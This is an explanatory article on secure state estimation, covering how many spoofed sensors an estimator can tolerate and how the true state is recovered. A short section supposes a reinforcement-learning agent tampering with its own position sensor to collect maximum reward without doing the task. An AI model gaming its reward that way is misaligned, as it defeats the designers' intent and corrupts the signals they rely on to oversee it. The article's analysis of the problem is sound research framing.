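# Secure state estimation under sensor spoofing, and what it implies for AI reward signals

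## What is being estimated, and what can an attacker do to the sensors?

Secure state estimation is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes by feedback. It studies when a computer can determine a physical system's true state from its sensors while an attacker falsifies the readings from some of them, and how much sensor redundancy this requires. The problem matters for power grids, water networks, cars and drones because they act automatically on readings that an outsider may be able to alter.

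### The plant and its model

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Sensors measure the plant, a controller (now usually a program) uses the measurements to decide what to do, and actuators such as valves and motors carry out the decision. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, gives the steam governor of 1788 as an early example of such a loop. The computers and networks between sensor and controller are much newer, and they give an attacker ways to get in. Cardenas lists eight points of attack, from the sensors and their communication links to the supervisory computers that operators use to change the settings.

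The state of a plant is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs, determine its future. Sensors rarely measure all of these numbers directly, so a program called the estimator computes the state from the readings and a model of the plant. The controller works from that estimate. A false reading distorts the estimate, and the controller then responds correctly to the estimated state instead of the real one.

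A cart on a straight, frictionless track is about the smallest useful example. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. Each second the position grows by the velocity, and the velocity stays as it was unless a motor pushes the cart. A cart that stands at 3 metres and rolls at 2 metres per second will be at 5 metres a second later, still rolling at 2. In general form, the model reads

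x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the list of the n state variables at time t, u(t) is the list of actuator inputs, and y(t) is the list of readings from the p sensors. The matrix A describes how the plant moves without inputs, B describes how the inputs change that motion, and C describes what each sensor measures, with one row per sensor. The last term, e(t), is the attack. Each entry is the amount the attacker adds to one sensor's reading, which is zero if the attacker leaves that sensor alone. For the cart, A = [[1,1],[0,1]], written row by row, and B is the column (0,1), since a push changes the velocity. A position sensor adds the row (1,0) to C, and a velocity sensor adds the row (0,1).

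Real plants are seldom linear, as Tabuada and Shoukry (2019) acknowledge in *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. The early results assumed linearity because their mathematical tools required it, and later work extends the ideas to nonlinear systems, at least conceptually. Most of the theory also sets the input u(t) to zero, because the defender designs the controller, knows the input, and can subtract its effect from the readings.

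### What honest readings reveal

We first need to know whether the sensors would be enough to determine the state without an attack. Suppose a single uncompromised sensor measures the cart's position as 3, then 5. The first reading gives the initial position, and the difference between the readings gives the velocity, 2. Together these are the whole initial state, and we can use the model to compute every later state from it.

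An unspoofed velocity sensor gives the same readings, 2, 2, 2 and so on, whether the cart started at 3 metres or at 300. Taking more readings doesn't help locate the cart, because its velocity doesn't depend on its position.

A plant with a given set of sensors is observable when uncorrupted readings over time determine the state uniquely. This holds if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CA^(T−1), where T is the number of readings, has rank n, meaning that it contains n independent rows. For the cart, the position sensor gives the stack [[1,0],[1,1]], which has rank 2, and the velocity sensor gives [[0,1],[0,1]], which has rank 1. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, treat this test as the special case of their theory in which the attacker controls zero sensors. They also show that readings beyond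 the first n (the first two, for the cart) cannot raise the number of false sensors an estimator can correct, because every higher power of A is a combination of the first n.

The same paper explains why much of the field focuses on estimation when the engineer's aim is control. If some controller can stabilise the plant fast enough despite attacks on a certain number of sensors, some estimator can recover the state despite those attacks. Engineers can therefore build the secure estimator first and attach an ordinary controller to it.

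### How an attack differs from noise and from a fault

Every real sensor is slightly inaccurate. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) models this error as random noise in the plant and the sensors, drawn from a bell curve of known width, and adds a separate term for what the attacker injects. An estimator can account for noise because its statistics are known. It predicts each reading from the model and computes the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction. Under noise alone, the residual varies around zero with a known spread, and a detector raises an alarm when it moves too far from zero. Robust control, another tradition, needs no statistics but assumes that disturbances stay below some maximum size.

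Neither assumption is safe against an attacker, who can add a millimetre or a kilometre to a position reading and can follow any pattern or none. Fawzi and colleagues therefore let the attacked entries of e(t) be arbitrary real numbers.

Faults are more like attacks, since a broken sensor can also be wildly wrong. But Cardenas observes that protections against faults generally assume that failures are independent and not malicious. If the cart has three position sensors that fail independently, two of them will hardly ever give the same wrong value at the same moment, so a majority vote is decent protection. But an attacker who controls two of the sensors can make both report 8 metres when the cart is at 3, and the majority vote will then give the wrong position.

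An attacker also increases the number of possible failures. Classical fault detection often builds one residual for each way the system can fail. Tabuada and Shoukry use a model of a power network with 35 sensors. An attacker who controls ten of them could have picked any of more than 183 million combinations, which is too many to run a separate detector for each.

Sandberg (2017) also notes, in the lecture slides *Control Systems Security Metrics and Risk Management*, that the usual conditions in fault detection take the plant's starting state as known, while those in security do not. If an attacker adds 5 metres to the cart's only position sensor from the first reading, an observer who knows that the cart started at 3 metres will see a reading of 8 and raise the alarm. To an observer who doesn't know, the readings look the same as those from a cart that started at 8. Faults tend to begin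 after a period of good readings, whereas an attacker may have been in place before the first reading.

If attacks can have any size and any pattern, estimation is impossible unless something else is limited. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) shows this by counting equations and unknowns. Reading three sensors twice gives six equations for the cart, but there are eight unknowns, made up of two state variables and six possible falsifications. A fourth sensor adds two equations and two unknowns, so the gap stays the same, and a longer record doesn't close it either.

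Knowing the attack's form may not help either. When A has the eigenvalue 1, as the cart's does, an estimator cannot in general separate the offset from the state, even when every falsification is known to be a constant offset. A cart shifted by 5 metres stays shifted by 5 metres, so its position sensors give the same readings as they would if the cart had not been shifted and an attacker had added 5 metres to each reading.

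The standard assumption is therefore a bound on s, the number of attacked sensors. The estimator is given s or an upper bound on it, but not which sensors are attacked. As a rough guide, s must be less than half of p, the total number of sensors. An engineer can reason about how many sensors an attacker can reach from where the devices are and who has access to them, but not about how far the attacker will falsify their readings.

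Most of the theory also assumes that the set of attacked sensors is fixed. Fawzi and colleagues argue that capturing a sensor takes a long time compared with the few readings an estimator needs, and that an attacker is unlikely to give up captured sensors at every step to take others. The assumption is weaker than it sounds, because a captured sensor may still report truthfully whenever the attacker chooses. It fits an intruder who breaks into devices one after another better than someone with a laser, who might move the beam between sensors from one reading to the next. In that case, s has to count every sensor the beam hits during the estimator's window.

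The field deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume that attackers know the full model and the true state at all times, have unlimited computing power, and can collude. Few real attackers have all these advantages. Anand and colleagues defend such assumptions as a worst-case benchmark, because a guarantee that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against a weaker one. But a proof that some attack would go unnoticed under these assumptions may describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

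### Why authentication does not settle the matter

If every sensor signs its messages cryptographically, the estimator can reject any that were altered on the way. This is sound protection against an intruder on the network, but Anand and colleagues warn that cryptography can add delays, which can make a feedback loop unstable.

Signing a sensor's readings does not help when the attacker spoofs the sensor itself. A sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, and only then is there anything to sign. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that the measurement itself cannot be authenticated. On the cart's track, a card held in front of a laser rangefinder produces a false distance with a valid signature.

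Their survey covers subtler methods. Microphones meant for speech pick up ultrasound, cameras meant for visible light respond to infrared, and sound at the right frequency makes the tiny moving parts of a gyroscope vibrate. In one demonstration, low-power electromagnetic signals caused cardiac implants to withhold pacing and deliver shocks. When the survey appeared, all publicly known attacks of this type had taken place in laboratories, so they show what is physically possible but give little evidence of how often such attacks happen. Three years later, *Sensor Security* (2022) described almost all defences as ad hoc.

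Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude cruder attacks, such as holding a flame to a thermometer, because the sensor correctly measures a quantity that somebody has changed. This distinction does not matter for state estimation. If the thermometer is supposed to represent the temperature of a whole tank, the flame makes the reading differ from Cx(t), and e(t) includes that difference. Similarly, Tabuada and Shoukry note that the results do not depend on whether an attacker falsifies the measurement at the sensor or on its link to the controller.

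Insiders are another problem. In 2000 a contractor in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, used radios and stolen software to make a laptop pass for a sewage pumping station, and over three months released more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage. Pasqualetti and colleagues cite the case as one that authentication would not have stopped. More broadly, they criticize conventional information security for not using the physics of the system. A signature can verify where a reading came from, but it can't be used to detect that the reading is physically implausible, as when a cart's reported position jumps from 3 metres to 40 metres in one second.

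### Where the theory came from

Engineers compared sensor readings with physical models to detect faults for decades before they worried about attackers. Around 2006, the term "cyber-physical system" came into use for plants run by networked computers, and some of the first papers on their security proposed detecting intruders the same way, by checking whether the plant behaved as its model predicted.

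Power grid operators estimate the state of the network from many meters and have routines for throwing out bad measurements. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can get past these routines with false data that fit a plausible state of the grid. The discovery in 2010 of Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, made the subject urgent. By 2012, Pasqualetti and colleagues had brought the known attacks into one mathematical framework and worked out which of them are impossible to detect.

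Fawzi and colleagues took their approach from error-correcting codes. Such a code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong and the receiver doesn't know which ones. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao had already extended the idea from bits to real numbers, where an error can be any size. In secure state estimation, the initial state is the message and the sensor readings are the symbols, a few of which the attacker corrupts. With a single reading per sensor and no motion, the condition for recovering the state is the same as the condition for recovering a message encoded in real numbers. A code's designer can choose the redundancy freely, but the engineer gets much of it from the plant, since the cart's successive positions are redundant because its motion follows A.

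### From sensor readings to rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that behaviour that brings more reward over time becomes more likely. A task specification is the designers' formal statement of what counts as success. It may be a formula for the reward or a condition on a whole run, such as "reach the 10-metre mark and never exceed 3 metres per second". A computer can evaluate either only on data, and in a physical task the data come from sensors.

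Suppose such an agent drives the cart's motor and gets a reward each second that is higher the closer the position reading is to 10. The designers want the cart itself at 10 metres, so the true reward would depend on the cart's actual position. The agent instead receives the observed reward, which depends on the sensor. If the agent can disturb the sensor, perhaps by ramming the end of the track until the rangefinder slips out of line, it may be able to collect the maximum reward with the cart in the wrong place. In control theory the attacker is an outsider working against the controller, but here one program is both, and training favours falsifying the readings wherever that yields more reward than doing the task. Which of the guarantees for spoofed sensors still hold when the agent can falsify the readings that determine its reward?

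## How many spoofed sensors can an estimator tolerate?

Suppose the cart has three sensors and an attacker controls at most one. With the motor off, the first position sensor gives three successive readings of 0, 1, 2, the second gives 5, 6, 7, and a velocity sensor gives 1, 1, 1. The two position sensors can't both be right, so the estimator has detected an attack.

The estimator still can't tell where the cart is. The cart may have started at 0 metres, with the attacker adding 5 metres to the second sensor's readings, or at 5 metres, with the attacker subtracting 5 metres from the first sensor's. Both explanations involve exactly one spoofed sensor, and the velocity readings fit both, however long the estimator collects them, because they don't depend on position.

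A second cart has a third position sensor, which reads 0, 1, 2, instead of a velocity sensor. If the cart started at 0 metres, one sensor must be false. If it started at 5 metres, two must be false, which is more than the attacker controls, so the estimator can rule out that start. Both carts have three sensors, but an estimator can correct an attack only on the cart with three position sensors.

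### The condition and its proof

Fawzi and colleagues found the general rule behind the two carts. They call s attacks correctable when some estimator returns the exact initial state for every possible initial state, every choice of s or fewer attacked sensors, and every set of numbers that the attacker adds to the readings. To put the rule in words, let us say that a sensor responds to a state z if it would give a nonzero reading at some time on a plant that started in z, with no attack and no input. Then:

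*An estimator can correct s attacks if and only if, for every state z other than zero, more than 2s sensors respond to z.*

In symbols,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2s for every z ≠ 0,

where supp picks out the sensors whose reading is nonzero at one moment, and T is the number of readings.

The state z = x_a − x_b is the difference between two starting states that the estimator might confuse. Because the model is linear, subtracting the honest readings for x_b from those for x_a gives the readings for a start in z. The sensors that respond to z are therefore the ones whose honest readings differ between the two starts. For the first cart, the starts at 5 and 0 metres differ by z = (5,0). The two position sensors respond to this z and the velocity sensor doesn't, but correcting one attack requires more than two sensors to respond.

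The proof has two halves. For the first, suppose that at most 2s sensors respond to some nonzero z. Split them into two groups, L_a and L_b, with at most s sensors in each, and compare two situations:

- The plant starts in z. The attacker controls L_b and makes those sensors read zero throughout.
- The plant starts in the zero state. The attacker controls L_a and makes those sensors give the readings they would have given after a start in z.

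In both situations, the sensors in L_a give the readings that z would produce and all the others read zero. Because the data are identical, any estimator must return the same answer in both situations, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

For the other half, suppose that no estimator can correct s attacks. Then two different initial states, x_a and x_b, can explain the same readings, the first with a set L_a of at most s spoofed sensors and the second with a set L_b of at most s. Any sensor outside both sets is unspoofed under both explanations, so its readings are the same for x_a and x_b, and it doesn't respond to their difference. Only the sensors in L_a and L_b can respond to it, and there are at most 2s of them. So if more than 2s sensors respond to every nonzero z, no such pair of states exists, and only one state explains the readings with s or fewer spoofed sensors.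 An estimator can find that state by trying every possible set of spoofed sensors, although this may take far too long.

The factor of 2 arises because the attacker controls only s sensors, but a wrong state can also fit the readings if up to s honest sensors are assumed to be false. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha, initially unaware of the earlier work, proved the same result for continuous-time systems in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*. They had expected to need more sensors than the attacker controls, but found it "somewhat unexpected" to need more than twice as many.

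An estimator that knows the true state can also work out the attack, because it can compute the honest readings from the state and subtract them from the ones it received. An estimator that can correct for an attack can therefore also identify the captured sensors, except that nobody can identify a captured sensor while the attacker lets it report truthfully.

### Taking sensors away

Checking this condition directly requires testing every possible z, and there are infinitely many. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, replaced it with a finite test. They call a plant s-sparse observable if it is still observable after any s sensors are removed, and they prove that the readings uniquely determine both the state and the attack if and only if the plant is 2s-sparse observable.

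The two conditions are equivalent. If removing some set of 2s sensors leaves the state undetermined, then there is a nonzero z to which none of the remaining sensors responds, so at most 2s sensors respond to z. Conversely, if at most 2s sensors respond to some nonzero z, removing them leaves sensors that can't distinguish z from zero. In the first cart, removing both position sensors leaves only the velocity sensor, which can't locate the cart. In the second, removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, and one unspoofed position sensor is enough to determine the state.

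Chong and colleagues state the condition in two parts. p must be greater than 2s, and the state must be observable from every group of p − 2s sensors. When measurement is continuous, as in their setting, the estimator can work from an arbitrarily short record. When readings are taken at separate times, it may need the first n readings, but never more.

Detection needs only half as much redundancy. An attack escapes detection if the readings could have come from the unattacked plant in some other state. This requires the unspoofed readings for the true state and that other state to differ only at sensors the attacker controls. If the plant is s-sparse observable, any two states give different unspoofed readings at more than s sensors, so an attacker who controls s sensors can't escape detection. The first cart is 1-sparse observable, so its estimator could detect that something was wrong.

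An estimator in that position can detect the attack and also narrow the state to a finite list of plausible ones, because each group of p − s sensors that might be unspoofed fits at most one state. For the first cart, the list has two entries, position 0 with velocity 1 and position 5 with velocity 1. The velocity is therefore known, and a controller could brake early enough for a cart in either position. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) shows how to compute such a list for certain nonlinear plants. Under its assumptions, s-sparse observability keeps the list finite, and 2s-sparse observability is enough to determine the state.

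### The plant as an error-correcting code

The comparison with error-correcting codes helps keep track of these numbers. A code is a set of permitted messages, called codewords, and the distance between two codewords is the number of places in which they differ. Here a codeword is the complete set of honest readings that one initial state produces, and each sensor's whole series of readings counts as one place. Let d be the smallest distance between any two different codewords. For a linear plant, d is the smallest number of sensors that respond to a nonzero z.

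To turn one codeword into another, an attacker has to change at least d places. An attacker who controls d − 1 sensors or fewer can't do this, so the estimator can detect any falsification. The estimator corrects a falsification by choosing the nearest codeword, which is sure to be the right one if s is less than d/2. The first cart has d = 2, so its estimator can detect an attack on one sensor but can't correct it. With d = 3, the second cart's estimator can detect attacks on up to two sensors and correct an attack on one.

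Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, worked out this correspondence and proved that an estimator can correct attacks on s sensors if and only if it can detect attacks on 2s sensors. They call d the dynamic security index because it is the smallest number of sensors an attacker must spoof to stay undetectable.

An estimator can't detect as many false sensors as possible while also correcting as many as possible. Suppose the attacker controls two of the second cart's three position sensors and adds 5 metres to both. The readings disagree, so a detector raises the alarm. But an estimator that assumes at most one sensor is false will reject the honest one and return a position 5 metres off. It can't detect this error, because a single false sensor could have produced the same readings. The guarantee holds only if at most s sensors are attacked, which the estimator can't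 confirm from the readings.

### Why the limit is one half

If the attacker controls half the sensors (2s = p), removing 2s sensors leaves none. No plant is observable without sensors, so no estimator can guarantee the right state once the attacker controls half the sensors. The attacker can make the readings from the captured half consistent with a false state, which leaves the estimator with two groups of equal size, each internally consistent.

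An estimator can therefore correct at most ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ attacks, the largest whole number below p/2. This limit is 1 for three or four sensors, 2 for five or six, and 17 for 35. With a fourth position sensor on the cart, the estimator can detect up to three attacks instead of two, but it can still correct only one.

This limit concerns what an estimator can guarantee in the worst case. Fawzi and colleagues allow any initial state, but they point out that an engineer may know more about it. If the cart's track runs only from 0 to 4 metres, a start at 5 metres is impossible, and the first cart's estimator can reject the second position sensor after all. An attacker may also fail to choose the false readings that produce a tie. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports recovery with half or more of the sensors corrupted, "as long as proper conditions are satisfied", which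 doesn't contradict the worst-case limit.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all plants reach the maximum, in the sense that if we drew the entries of A and C at random from a continuous range, the probability of missing it would be zero. Their proof also covers attacks on actuators, but for sensors alone the argument is short. A plant is sure to reach the maximum if each sensor on its own is enough to determine the state, because the state can then be recovered from whichever sensors remain. For a single sensor and n readings, the matrix that must have rank n is square, and its determinant is a polynomial in the entries of A and C. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve in the plane has no area. So it is enough to find one plant for which the determinant isn't zero. One example is a plant that passes the values of its state variables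 round in a circle, since a sensor that measures one variable reads all of them in turn.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds because the cart's matrices aren't random. Its velocity sensor has an exact zero in C, and engineers' models are full of such zeros. Suppose we remove this one by letting the velocity sensor pick up a thousandth of the position as well. Mathematically, the first cart then reaches the maximum of one correctable attack. A start at 0 metres would give velocity readings of 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and a start at 5 metres would give 1.005, 1.006, 1.007, so the estimator could tell them apart. In practice, an error of 5 millimetres per second in the velocity sensor would be enough to make the two starts indistinguishable again.

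Treating observability as a yes-or-no condition misses this difference, but Lee and colleagues give a measure that captures it. When noise stays below a known maximum, their estimator's error stays below that maximum times a constant. The constant grows as the system comes closer to being unobservable from the sensors left after removing 2s of them. An engineer checking whether a plant tolerates two attacks should therefore consider the size of this constant as well as whether the observability condition holds.

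### Which sensors count

A quicker way to find which sensors matter is to check which ones respond to the eigenvectors of A. An eigenvector is a nonzero state v that the plant's motion only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ, so that Av = λv. If a sensor responds to v at all, it does so at the first reading, so the number of responding sensors is the number of nonzero entries in Cv.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that when the n eigenvalues of A all have different magnitudes, it is enough to check that more than 2s sensors respond to each eigenvector. From any starting state, the part of the motion with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates, so any sensor that responds to that eigenvector must also respond to the starting state. But their assumption excludes many plants. The cart has the eigenvalue 1 twice, and an oscillating plant has eigenvalues in pairs of equal magnitude.

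Lee and colleagues showed that the test works for any A. They start from the classical observability result that if a group of sensors cannot determine the state, some eigenvector produces no response from any sensor in the group. Therefore, at least one eigenvector is always among the z to which the fewest sensors respond.

Up to scaling, the cart has only one eigenvector, (1,0), which describes a cart standing still at 1 metre. Only position sensors respond to it, so the cart's tolerance depends only on the number of position sensors. With two position sensors and a hundred velocity sensors, the one-half limit would allow the estimator to correct 50 spoofed sensors, but it can't correct any.

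Other plants have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues simulate three rotating masses joined by flexible shafts. Three sensors measure the angles of the masses, and two measure the differences between neighbouring angles. Five sensors could in principle let an estimator correct two attacks. But if all three masses turn by the same amount, the differences don't change, so only the three angle sensors respond and the estimator can correct only one attack.

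The power network that Fawzi and colleagues use is a starker case, because an attacker needs to control only one particular sensor to shift the estimated angles without detection. That sensor measures the angle of a generator's rotor, while the other 34 measure the power entering the network or flowing along its lines. Power flows depend on the differences between angles, so the plant is unobservable without the angle sensor. Fawzi and colleagues kept this sensor out of the attacker's reach in their simulations of the network.

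| Plant | Sensors (p) | Smallest number that respond (d) | Attacks an estimator can detect | Attacks it can correct | Limit from p alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 2 position and 1 velocity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cart, 3 position | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart, 2 position and 100 velocity | 102 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Three rotating masses | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Power network | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

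In each of the weak cases, sensors that measure rates or differences don't detect a uniform shift in position or angle. To make a plant more tolerant, an engineer should find the eigenvector that the fewest sensors respond to and add sensors that respond to it. Adding more of an already plentiful kind of sensor may not increase the plant's tolerance.

The eigenvector test can also save a lot of work. An engineer checking directly that a plant with 35 sensors tolerates five attacks would have to test it with each of the 183 million possible groups of ten sensors removed. If the plant has ten state variables and ten different eigenvalues, there are only ten eigenvectors to check. The saving disappears when one eigenvalue has several independent eigenvectors, because every combination of them is also an eigenvector and needs checking. For the general problem, Fawzi and colleagues cite evidence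 that a method much faster than trying every group is very unlikely to exist.

### Raising the tolerance with feedback

An engineer can raise the tolerance by adding sensors, which changes C. Fawzi and colleagues show that changing how the plant moves can also raise it. In their scenario, a local controller next to the plant reads the sensors over a wire that the attacker can't reach. A remote supervisor receives readings from the same sensors over a wireless link, and the attacker can falsify some of these. The local controller applies an input u = Kx, which depends on the state x, so the plant moves according to A + BK instead of A. The supervisor has K but doesn't receive the individual inputs, so it can't subtract them.

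Suppose the cart's local controller pushes with a strength of −0.1 times the position minus 0.7 times the velocity. This pulls the cart back towards 0 metres, and harder the further away it is, so the velocity now depends on the position. If the cart starts at 0 metres with a velocity of 1, the velocity sensor reads 1, 0.3, −0.01. If it starts at 5 metres with the same velocity, the sensor reads 1, −0.2, −0.66. When the two position sensors disagree, the supervisor can therefore use the velocity sensor to decide between them, so the first cart now tolerates one attack, the most that three sensors allow.

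The general theorem covers any plant that a single input can steer to every state, provided every sensor measures something. For almost any choice of eigenvalues with different magnitudes, there is a K that gives the plant those eigenvalues and makes every sensor respond to every eigenvector. The proof uses the fact that an eigenvector of A + BK with eigenvalue λ is proportional to (λI − A)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. A given sensor fails to respond to this eigenvector for only finitely many values of λ. For the cart, the eigenvector is proportional to (1, λ − 1), so the velocity sensor responds unless λ is 1. Because the eigenvalues also determine how quickly the plant settles, the engineer can choose almost any settling behaviour and still have the maximum tolerance.

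The method protects a supervisor from attacks on the wireless link, but it depends on the local controller receiving true sensor readings. If the attacker falsifies the sensors themselves, the local controller also works from false data, and the plant no longer moves according to A + BK. Noise matters here too, because a very weak pull would make only a tiny difference in the velocity readings, as with the sensor that picked up a thousandth of the position.

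### Nonlinear plants

The one-half limit doesn't depend on linearity. For any two initial states that a plant's sensors could otherwise tell apart, an attacker who controls half the sensors can make half the readings fit one state and half fit the other, and either half could be the false one. Linearity makes it simple to test whether a plant has enough redundancy, because we can test the differences between states instead of every pair of states, and the result doesn't depend on which known input the controller applies. In a nonlinear plant, an input can make an otherwise observable state unobservable.

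Researchers have extended the condition to some classes of nonlinear plant. Chong and colleagues note that their theorem holds unchanged if the only nonlinear terms are functions of the known input, because an estimator can compute and subtract them. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers smooth plants whose states and inputs stay within known bounds and whose sensors each reveal the same part of the state under every input. For these plants, its method detects attacks on s sensors if the plant stays observable after any s sensors are removed, and estimates the state if the plant stays observable after any 2s are removed. These thresholds are the same as in the linear case, but the estimate approaches the true state over time instead of reaching it after n readings.

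An estimator that only has to approach the true state sometimes needs less information from its sensors. Chong and colleagues observe that the sensors then have to reveal only those differences between states that don't die out by themselves. If all differences die out, one could ignore the sensors, run a copy of the model from any starting guess, and wait for it to converge. Sensors would then speed this up and track the effects of disturbances. This wouldn't work for the cart without feedback, because a difference of 5 metres between two starting positions remains 5 metres.

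Gootzen and Chong (2026), in *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements*, study an example from power distribution. Their system is a linear plant with a nonlinear element in its feedback loop. Each customer has an inverter, which connects home generation to the grid, and the nonlinear element is the rule the inverter uses to adjust its output to the voltage. A monitoring centre receives voltage readings from all the customers at irregular intervals. If fewer than half of the sensors are under attack and the estimator's design satisfies a set of matrix inequalities, the error is guaranteed to stay below a bound that doesn't depend on what the attacker does.

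Gootzen and Chong simulated five customers on a 230-volt line, two of them with false readings. The falsifications peaked at the equivalent of about 11 volts for one customer and 16 for the other, and readings came 0.2 to 1 second apart. The root-mean-square error in the estimated voltages was 0.0234 volts. Two false sensors out of five, the most that the one-half limit permits, can therefore be harmless on a nonlinear plant with intermittent readings. This plant is probably easier than the cart, because the inverters' output in this model decays when nothing drives it. Gootzen and Chong also assume that all the customers transmit at the same moments, which they acknowledge may not be realistic for a low-voltage grid.

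## How is the true state computed from partly false readings?

If at most s sensors are false and the plant is 2s-sparse observable, only one state can explain the readings. The estimator still has to find that state without information about which sensors are false.

### Searching for sensors that agree

The most direct method goes through the groups of p − s sensors one by one. For each group, the estimator computes the state that best fits the group's readings, usually by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals. If that sum is zero, the state fits every reading in the group exactly, and the estimator returns it.

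Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, prove that a state that fits the readings of p − s sensors is the true one, even if the group includes captured sensors. At most s sensors in the group are false, so at least p − 2s are honest. Because the plant is observable from any p − 2s sensors, the honest readings fit only the true state. A state that fits the whole group also fits those readings, so it must be the true one. Any captured sensor in the group must therefore have been reporting truthfully.

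On the cart with three position sensors, the first and third sensors read 0, 1, 2 and the second read 5, 6, 7. Of the three possible pairs, only the first and third sensors agree. The search ends with this pair, whose readings give a starting position of 0 metres and a velocity of 1.

Checking every group becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. With 20 sensors, of which 5 may be false, there are 15,504 groups of 15, and a computer can check them all. With 60 sensors, of which 20 may be false, there are about 4.2 quadrillion groups of 40. At a million groups per second, checking them would take more than 130 years.

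Fawzi and colleagues describe a version of the search that works without knowing s. It looks for the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain the readings, and it finds the true state whenever any estimator is guaranteed to. However, the search is still combinatorial.

### Adding up the discrepancies

Counting the sensors that disagree with a candidate state gives little guidance on where to look next. If the estimator moves the candidate a little closer to the truth, the count usually stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues therefore replace the count with a sum. For each sensor, they take the size of the discrepancy between its readings and those it should have given, and they choose the state x that minimises the total:

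‖Y₁ − O₁x‖ + ‖Y₂ − O₂x‖ + … + ‖Y_p − O_p x‖

Here Y_i is the series of readings from sensor i, and O_i x is the series that the sensor would give without spoofing if the system started in state x. The double bars stand for the size of a series, such as the square root of the sum of its squares. This total is a convex function of x, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software can find one quickly. Candès and Tao had made the same replacement, known as a convex relaxation, for error-correcting codes.

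Suppose the cart stands still and its three position sensors read 0, 5 and 0 metres. The discrepancies between the readings and the cart's position add up to 5 metres if the cart is at 0 and 10 metres if it is at 5. The total is lowest at the median reading, 0, and would still be lowest there if the false sensor read 5,000. A least-squares fit would instead give the mean, about 1.7 metres, which the attacker could shift as far as they liked by changing the false reading.

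The relaxed method is sure to correct s attacks if and only if, for every nonzero state z and every group K of s sensors,

sum of ‖O_i z‖ over the sensors in K < sum of ‖O_i z‖ over all the other sensors.

This is stricter than the 2s condition, which depends only on how many sensors respond to z and not on how strongly they respond. Suppose the first position sensor reports in decimetres and nobody has converted its readings to metres. The cart is at 0 metres, and the attacker makes this sensor read 50. An estimate of 0 metres gives discrepancies that add up to 50. An estimate of 5 metres fits the first sensor perfectly and is off by 5 for each of the other two, for a total of 10. The relaxed method therefore returns 5 metres, although a search for the smallest set of false sensors would have returned 0.

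Converting the readings to metres solves the problem for the cart. In a plant with many state variables, the sensor that responds most strongly to one z may hardly respond to another, so there may be no scaling that satisfies the condition for every z. Some plants satisfy it whenever fewer than half the sensors are spoofed. One example is a plant that passes the values of its state variables round in a circle, with one sensor on each variable. Every sensor records the same numbers in a different order, so all the responses have the same size, and any group of fewer than half the sensors accounts for less than half the total.

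Fawzi and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated plant with 25 state variables and 20 sensors, running 200 simulations for each number of attacked sensors. The false signals were 20 times as large as the state. With up to five attacked sensors, the method recovered the state exactly every time, within 15 readings. A random plant can almost surely tolerate nine, so the relaxation was faster but gave less protection than was possible. On the power network with 35 sensors, it succeeded every time with up to four attacked sensors and in more than 90% of cases with up to twelve.

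These success rates describe random attacks. An attacker who knows the method could look for a z and a group K that violate the condition, then make the sensors in K read as if the plant had started z away from its true state. The proof of the condition shows that the total is then no higher at the false state than at the true one.

### Learning from contradictions

When a group of 15 sensors fails the test in an exhaustive search, the estimator rules out only that group. But often a few of the 15 already contradict each other, so every other group that contains those few will fail too. Shoukry and colleagues built an estimator, Imhotep-SMT, that takes advantage of this.

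The algorithm combines a least-squares routine with a satisfiability solver, which looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Each sensor has one such value, which marks it as attacked or not, and at first the only condition is that at most s sensors are attacked. The solver selects a set of sensors to treat as attacked, and the least-squares routine checks whether a single state fits the readings from the rest. If none does, the routine finds a small group of these remaining sensors whose readings are inconsistent with each other and adds the condition that at least one sensor in the group is attacked. The solver then selects a new set that meets all the conditions so far.

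For the cart with three position sensors, the solver might first propose that no sensor is attacked. The routine finds that the first and second sensors contradict each other, so at least one of them is false. The solver then proposes that the first is attacked, but the routine finds that the second and third also contradict each other. Since at most one sensor is false, the second must be the false one.

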